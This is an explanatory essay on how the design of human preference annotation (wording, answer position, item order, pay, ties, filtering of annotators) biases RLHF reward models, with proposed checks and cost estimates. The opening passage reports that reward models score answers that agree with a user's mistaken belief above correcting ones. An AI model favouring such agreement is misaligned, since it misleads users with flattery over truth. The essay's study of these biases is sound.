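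Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. These tests don't show whether the bias came from annotators. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias would be stronger if annotators judged answers to their own prompts, because the annotators would share the mistaken belief.

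### Can the question change the learned reward?

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiments on this, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people a simple delivery game on a grid, including the points for every event, and asked them to compare short stretches of driving. A person could judge each stretch by partial return, the points collected along the way, or by regret, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible decisions. A car that picks up a coin while heading away from its destination does well on partial return but badly on regret.

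The researchers tried to push randomly assigned groups towards one rule or the other, then trained reward functions on each group's choices. They judged each reward function by how well a computer player following it would do in the real game.

| Intervention | People per group | Did choices move towards the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both rules | Yes, for both |
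| Training people in the rule | 10 | Yes, for both rules | Only for regret |
| Training in one game, choices in another | 10 | Only for partial return | Yes, for both |
| Changing the question | 9 | Clearly only for partial return | Yes, for both |

The last intervention is the closest to a framing effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording changed people's choices only slightly, but the changes carried over to the learned rewards, as differences in layout seemed to with the hate speech classifiers. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to steer people towards expected outcomes significantly moved them towards regret instead.

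With nine or ten people per group, a couple of unusual participants could produce some of these differences, and the statistical tests seem to count individual choices rather than people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the improvement in the learned rewards by eye from graphs. They also point out that the rules mostly give the same result for single answers from a language model, so the results matter more for long tasks. The experiments show that the way of asking can affect a learned reward, but they don't measure how large an order or stake effect would be, because they varied neither pay nor the order of items.

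Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied finished reward models instead. They used ten public models to score every token in the vocabulary (each word or fragment the model can read) as a reply to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" and then to the same question about the worst thing ever. They measured how steeply the scores rose or fell with emotional tone, using a list that rates words from −5 to 5.

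For "best", the slope was steeper among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. For "worst", it was steeper among negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models individually. The scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse of the scores for "best", since some replies, such as "depends", scored well on both.

Christian and colleagues suggest that developers may cause part of this by always asking annotators which response is better, never which is worse. The idea is reasonable, because people do sometimes weigh good features more when choosing and bad features more when rejecting. But the study varied the prompt given to the model, not the question given to annotators, and it had no reward models trained on answers to "which is worse?" for comparison.

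The best-and-worst result has other possible explanations. A positive word is a sensible reply to the first prompt but a strange one to the second, so a reward model that uses the prompt should score the word differently in each case. The test also has reward models score single words, whereas annotators mostly compare whole answers. And *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different language models had different value biases even when trained on the same preference data, so some of a reward model's quirks predate the annotators' labels. The result is therefore a reason to test whether the question's wording matters, but not yet evidence that it does.

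### Don't large datasets average errors away?

Averaging reduces some errors. If some annotators like formal answers and others dislike them equally, their preferences will roughly cancel out in a large enough group. If answers are placed on the left or right at random, more data also lowers the chance that one kind of answer appears on the left too often.

Random mistakes shrink the estimated reward gaps between answers, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this. If annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.78 and a true gap of 3 as 1.83. The answers stay in the same order, and a developer who knows the error rate can allow for the mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues did.

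A shared bias reaches the reward model in full, however many judgements are collected. In the length example, a million low-stakes judgements would give the same gap of −0.1 as a thousand, only with more confidence.

Annotators who share working conditions may also provide less information than their number suggests. The correction for correlated tweet labels applies here too. For clusters of n people, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write it as

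effective sample = number of annotators / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

With 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and a within-cluster correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 48. A shift from 50% to 53% would be nearly two standard errors if all 1,000 were independent, but less than half of one with 48. The correlation makes the bias harder to detect without reducing it. Nobody has measured ρ for preference annotators, so the true loss of effective sample size could be much smaller.

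In Wu's experiments, swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by just 0.9 percentage points, which a developer might barely notice. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. Swapping 16% of the labels halved it for a small model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one.

The kind of pair also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps almost destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is a concern because slots and earlier items influence close pairs the most, but real data should lose less of the signal than Wu's did. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas an annotator who can't tell two answers apart will still pick the better one about half the time.

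Accuracy is an even poorer guide when the bias is systematic. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training, made by the same annotators under the same conditions. If those annotators favour long answers because they are in a hurry, a reward model that has learned the same bias will predict their choices better than one that hasn't.

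## How should comparisons be collected so that these effects can be seen and removed?

A reward model that predicts its annotators well may have learned their habits along with their judgement, so developers have to build tests for those habits into data collection. Most of the measures are cheap, and experimental economists already use several of them. The most ambitious is a trial that varies annotators' pay, which nobody seems to have run on preference comparisons.

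### Shuffling answers and items

Which answer goes on the left should be randomised, and it matters whether this is done once per pair or separately for each annotator. *DARC* (2026), which presents a method for handling disagreement between annotators, randomised the order separately for each annotator and each comparison in its human evaluation. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with real forum posts, randomised the order "at the item level". If that means once per pair, everyone who judged the pair saw the same answer on the left.

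Suppose two answers are equally good and the left slot has the bonus of 0.4 used earlier. Each annotator then picks the left answer 60% of the time. If five annotators see the same arrangement, the majority picks the left answer 68% of the time. Randomising the order once per pair cancels this bias over many pairs, but each pair's majority verdict is still less reliable than it looks. Randomising the order separately for each annotator gives neither answer an advantage.

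Fresh tosses also make slot effects easy to detect. If the slot has no influence, the left answer should win half of the comparisons on average, excluding ties, however much people differ in taste. With about 2,180 comparisons, a test would detect a real shift from 50% to 53% four times out of five (80% power).

Developers often check for slot effects less carefully. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, scored from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). They describe the position bias as low because the average score is small relative to the standard deviation. But the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, whereas the uncertainty of the average is its standard error, which is far smaller here.

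| Subset | Comparisons | Average score | Distance from zero, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 | 2.0 |
| Science and maths | 4,918 | 0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 | 2.2 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.3 |

The overall average is close to zero only because code leans towards the first response while the other subsets lean slightly towards the second. The lean in code is 6.3 standard errors, which would be almost impossible if the order were random and annotators ignored it. Either stronger models wrote more of the first responses, which Wang and colleagues mention as a possibility, or annotators favoured the first of two long pieces of code. Randomising the order would have ruled out the first explanation without any extra annotation.

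Shuffling the items separately for each annotator is almost as easy. *DARC* did this, and so did Liu and colleagues in their test of golden questions. Shuffling spreads any drift evenly over topics. It also makes the previous item random, so a developer can test whether people who have just judged a medical question put more weight on accuracy in the next comparison.

Shuffling isn't always possible. The turns of a conversation have to stay in order, and a system that chooses each pair based on earlier answers can't shuffle the pairs freely. Such a system could still choose a tenth of its pairs at random. If the weight on kindness also rises during a session among those random pairs, the annotators are changing, regardless of how the system selects the other pairs.

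### Giving some people only one task

Holt and Laury avoided task-order effects in 2005 by giving most people a single list. Annotators have to make more than one comparison each, but some of them could do only one kind of task.

Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators rate each response on five scales, including correctness and verbosity, before they say which is better. Someone who has just rated verbosity may give it more weight in the comparison. A developer could test this by having a random tenth of annotators skip the ratings and comparing their choices with everyone else's.

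*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The annotators started with prompts supplied by the researchers, then used their own. If people judge answers to their own prompts differently, the cause could be either the prompts or the practice they have already had. Letting a random half start with their own prompts would separate these causes, at least in the first block of work, before anyone has had practice. The second block would show how much the first block affects later judgments.

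This costs nothing if everyone still does both blocks. Limiting each person to one task is more expensive because the company has to recruit and train more people. Community Alignment annotators, for example, each did ten training conversations, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations in the dataset. The groups also have to be fairly large because people differ from each other.

### Repeating and rewording comparisons

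Repeating comparisons shows how noisy people's judgments are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

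The researchers then trained and tested their model only on the "much better" pairs because these were more consistent. That is a drastic step given the evidence, since the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, even before allowing for the answers coming from only ten people. With 400 repeats, the standard error of an overall repeat rate near 70% would be about 2 points, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between people.

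Half of the repeats should have the slots reversed, to expose habits such as always picking the left answer. But reversed repeats are a poor way to detect a general slot effect. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 and the left slot has a bonus of 0.4. If slots are assigned at random, the left answer wins 59% of the time, 9 points more than it would without the bonus. People repeat their choice 54.5% of the time when the slots are unchanged and 51.1% when they are reversed, a difference of only 3.4 points. The left answer's share of wins is therefore a better measure of the slot effect than repeats, which are more useful for measuring noise. Calculating that share for each annotator will also show whether some favour the left slot and others the right.

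Repeating an item in the same layout can't show whether the layout matters. When Reiter and colleagues reran language models, median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 with the same task design and 0.76 with a different one. People may be less sensitive to such changes than models, but a company can't measure this if it only ever uses one screen layout.

A developer could also vary the question, asking half of the annotators which answer is better and the other half which is worse, then reversing the second set of labels. If people weigh flaws more heavily when looking for the worse answer, the two sets will differ on pairs where one answer is brilliant but contains a mistake. Splitting the annotators this way requires no extra labels. Asking the same person both questions requires one more label per pair, but shows which people change their judgment. If some do, the developer still has to decide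 which question is closer to what the model should learn.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else. None of these checks can catch that problem, but asking annotators for reasons may help. HelpSteer3 annotators justified each preference in 10 to 50 words, and Community Alignment annotators were asked for a written reason for 28% of annotations during the main collection.

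### Letting people say they have no preference

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people could call two answers "about the same", and did so in 148 of the 821 judgements that passed the quality checks (18%). HelpSteer3 had no such option, so annotators had to favour one response, if only slightly, or reject the pair as invalid.

Forcing annotators to choose can reveal small differences that they would otherwise ignore, but it also collects labels on the pairs where the slot and the previous item have the most influence. A tie option removes some of that influence, though lazy annotators can use it to avoid reading. If developers drop the ties, they lose the information that the two answers are close in quality.

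It is probably best to give annotators two extra buttons, "equally good" and "can't judge", as Christiano and colleagues did for their video clips. A developer who is unsure could give the buttons to a random half of annotators. If the other half, who must pick a winner, choose one position more often on pairs that the first half call equal, the tie option is worth having.

### A trial of pay

To learn how stakes affect comparisons, a company would have to assign pay at random. Comparing annotators who already earn different amounts won't work, because their pay may reflect other differences between them. Community Alignment's rates ranged from $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country, so any difference between its higher-paid and lower-paid annotators could come from education or country.

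Three schemes would separate the amount of pay from what it depends on:

- $50 an hour
- $60 an hour
- $50 an hour plus a bonus for passing checks, set so that it averages $10 an hour

The first two schemes differ only in the amount. The last two cost the same on average, but only one rewards care. The company should assign the schemes after recruitment and training, because a higher advertised rate would attract different people. It should also report who leaves, since the bonus may drive out careless annotators without making anyone more careful. Their leaving might still be useful to the company, but it would be a different effect.

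All three groups should judge the same pairs, including some made by changing one feature of an answer. An editor could add 100 words of padding, insert a wrong sum, or make the tone more confident. In ordinary data these features go together, so an apparent preference for long answers may be a preference for complete ones.

For any two of the schemes, the analysis needs one equation:

log-odds of preferring A = γ·z + Σ (β_k + δ_k·S) · (x_Ak − x_Bk)

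The terms are:

- x_Ak and x_Bk: how much of feature k each answer has, where the features are length, correctness and confident tone
- S: 0 for annotators on one scheme and 1 for those on the other
- β_k: the weight on feature k under the first scheme
- δ_k: how much that weight changes under the second
- z: 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, so that γ is the slot bonus

The quantities of interest are the three δs, which capture Fitzgerald's interaction between stakes and a feature. The average label may not show this interaction at all. If answers are randomly placed on the left or right, the left answer is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, so it wins half the time whether a group ignores length or always picks the longer answer. For single ratings, the average could stay the same if annotators on one scheme marked long answers up and short answers down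 by equal amounts.

Fitting weights like these is practical. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to help score pairs of answers on about a dozen features, such as relevance and formatting, and estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices. Pay was fixed at $14 an hour.

A trial like this could cause trouble among annotators, who would earn different amounts for the same work. Scale AI, which managed most of the HelpSteer3 annotators, runs discussion channels where they could compare pay. The company could announce that there are several pay schemes and rotate everyone through them. It could then base the main comparison on the first period only, because the later periods would be open to the same objection as Holt and Laury's first experiment.

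### How many people would it take?

Take the pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other. Suppose annotators on one scheme choose the longer copy 50% of the time, and the company wants to detect a rise to 53% on another. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of independent comparisons per group is

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

Here 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single choice, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. Because the 0.03 is squared, detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many comparisons.

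The earlier correction for clusters applies here too, because some people like long answers more than others do. If each person makes m comparisons and ρ is the correlation between two of that person's choices, the company has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Nobody has measured ρ for this kind of choice. A value of 0.05 would mean that people's rates of choosing the longer answer have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which doesn't seem excessive. The table shows what the trial would need if ρ were 0.05. The third row uses 67 comparisons per person, the median in Community Alignment.

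| Comparisons per person | Comparisons per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,360 | 4,360 |
| 10 | 6,320 | 632 |
| 67 | 18,750 | 280 |
| 500 | 113,140 | 226 |

Collecting more comparisons from the same people soon stops helping, because the trial needs at least 4,360 × 0.05 = 218 people per group however many comparisons each person makes. A company with 40 trusted contractors can't run it. If ρ were 0.1, the design in the third row would need 495 people per group instead of 280.

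The analysis must also allow for the clustering. One way is to bootstrap by person, as Fitzgerald did for the yoghurt and anchoring experiments. The analyst randomly draws as many people as in the original data, with replacement, keeps each person's answers together, and refits the equation. After 10,000 repetitions, the spread of the δs gives their standard errors. The model of Jack and colleagues is an alternative because it gives each person their own preference.

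The effects of slot and item order are easier to study than the effect of pay, because each annotator can experience both conditions, whereas pay has to differ between annotators. An annotator who loves long answers will love them on either side of the screen, so her taste cancels out when we compare her choices in the two conditions.

### Paying people with the answer they chose

Annotators could have the same reason to answer truthfully as people filling in a price list. Each annotator would bring a task of their own, such as a job application, and compare answers from two models. A random draw would then select one of their comparisons, and the model they preferred in it would help them finish the task.

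Suppose an annotator makes ten comparisons, and in each the better model would save her 20 minutes. If she values her time at $30 an hour, the right choice is worth $10, and a careless one costs her $1 on average because each comparison has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn. That is about twelve times the expected cost of a careless tick in row 7 of Holt and Laury's original list. The company doesn't need to know the right answer, so the scheme, unlike golden questions, also covers questions of taste.

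Among the recent datasets, Community Alignment asked people to judge by their own opinion and let them write some of the prompts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people which answer to their own past questions they would prefer to receive. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other one 42%. Automatic judges favoured personalised answers considerably more often, which is a good reason to ask users themselves. But nothing further happened as a result of the users' choices, so economists would call those choices hypothetical.

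Payment by consequence has serious limits:

- **Harmful requests:** someone who wants help with a crime would prefer the model that provides it.
- **Hidden mistakes:** a patient can't tell which medical answer is wrong, and may find out only years later or never.
- **Flattery:** a person who likes being told that her business plan is brilliant will choose more of the same.
- **Work for other people:** the reward gives a translator no particular reason to choose what the reader needs.

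The incentive is also weak when the two models are about equally good, though a mistake then matters less. Annotators who already have a good chatbot won't value half an hour with an experimental one, so the prize may be worth much less than $10. The scheme seems best suited to everyday writing and planning, where people can judge the result and bear its consequences. Even there, the annotator is choosing a model to work with, so she may pick the one she expects to be better later over the one that gave the better answer now.

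### What recent datasets record

Researchers can correct for order or layout only if someone recorded them. Each label should be stored with the position of each answer, the item's place in the session, the version of the screen, the exact wording of the question, the time spent and the pay scheme. Storing this costs almost nothing. A public release could replace exact times and pay rates with broader categories to protect the annotators' privacy.

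Recent datasets document their annotators and guidelines quite well. Wang and colleagues published their full guidelines and a breakdown of annotators by country, and reported that three to five people judged each pair, but they describe pay only in general terms. Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs. Translated, the company that managed the multilingual part, says its active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage.

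Scale AI's annotators also often called a response "better" or "much better", while Translated's mostly gave milder ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. We can't tell which from the data, because each company labelled different material. Having both companies judge the same few hundred pairs would have helped separate differences between annotators from differences in the material.

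*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports more detail on pay and timing, including the range of hourly rates and the dates of both waves of collection. It also gives the full instructions and the order of the two kinds of prompt. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was related to the prompt. The researchers removed more than 350 annotators for failing several checks of various kinds.

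Attention tests catch people who don't read, but they are little help in judging whether careful people would answer the same way twice. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, alternative wordings or timing data needed to check. Companies' private data may be better, but outsiders can't tell. Lambert lists as an open question whether repeatedly labelling preferences changes them. Recording each item's position would be the obvious first step in studying this.

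### Are the checks too expensive?

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that testing every label would cost too much, and recommend testing small subsets instead. A rough budget supports this recommendation. If a company wants 40,000 pairs with three labels each, and each label takes five minutes and costs $4, as in the invented example earlier, the labels cost $480,000 before any testing.

| Measure | Added cost |
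|---|---|
| Random slots, shuffled items and full records | Close to nothing |
| Repeating 5% of the labels | $24,000 |
| Making one item in ten a check with a known answer | About $50,000 |
| Trial of three pay schemes, with 280 people in each | About $31,000 in extra pay |
| Repeating every label | $480,000 |

The trial is cheap here because its 56,000 comparisons can be taken from the 120,000 that the company was already buying. The $31,000 covers the extra $10 an hour on two of the schemes. The edited pairs would cost extra, and they are less useful than ordinary pairs for training a reward model.

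All of these figures depend heavily on the time per label. The 29 professional annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. At that pace, repeating even 5% of comparisons takes a small team a noticeable amount of time, but the team should still randomise the slots and keep records.

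### Who gets filtered out?

Developers who have consistency scores may want to remove every annotator with a low one. They already filter annotators a good deal, mostly by agreement with other people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that the InstructGPT team used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators, and describes this as treating annotators as an extension of the designers' own judgement. For *Cheems*, pairs of annotators had to reach 90% agreement, and they settled their differences by discussing the guidelines rather than by personal judgement.

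Discarding judgements that disagree makes sense if the aim is to apply a rulebook, but it is harmful if the aim is to learn what people want. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, all of them sincerely but only slightly. Five people judge the pair, and the developer keeps the three most similar judgements, as HelpSteer3 did. At least three of the five always agree, so the kept judgements are always unanimous and any dissent is lost. Over many such pairs, A wins 84% of the time instead of 70%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.85 to 1.64.

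Checking people's answers against their own earlier answers, rather than against other people's, is fairer to those with minority views. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asked people what a robot should do in various situations, repeated the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant. It then gave more weight to people who answered consistently, so someone with unusual but steady views kept her full influence.

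But twenty repeats are few for judging an individual. If each repeat showed only whether the two answers matched, a person who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score between 65% and 95%. *RobotEQ* participants could select several actions in each scenario, so each repeat gives somewhat more information. As with bonuses for consistency, the scores would also favour people who follow a simple rule over people who are torn between the options.

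Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, so removing them can change the average rating as well as the noise. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which makes a filter less likely to exclude a particular group, though unrecorded traits could still matter.

It seems safer to keep every label and attach the consistency score to it. The developer can then train one reward model that weights the labels by these scores and another that doesn't. Where the two models rank answers differently, the developer should look at who disagreed and why before deciding which ranking to trust.
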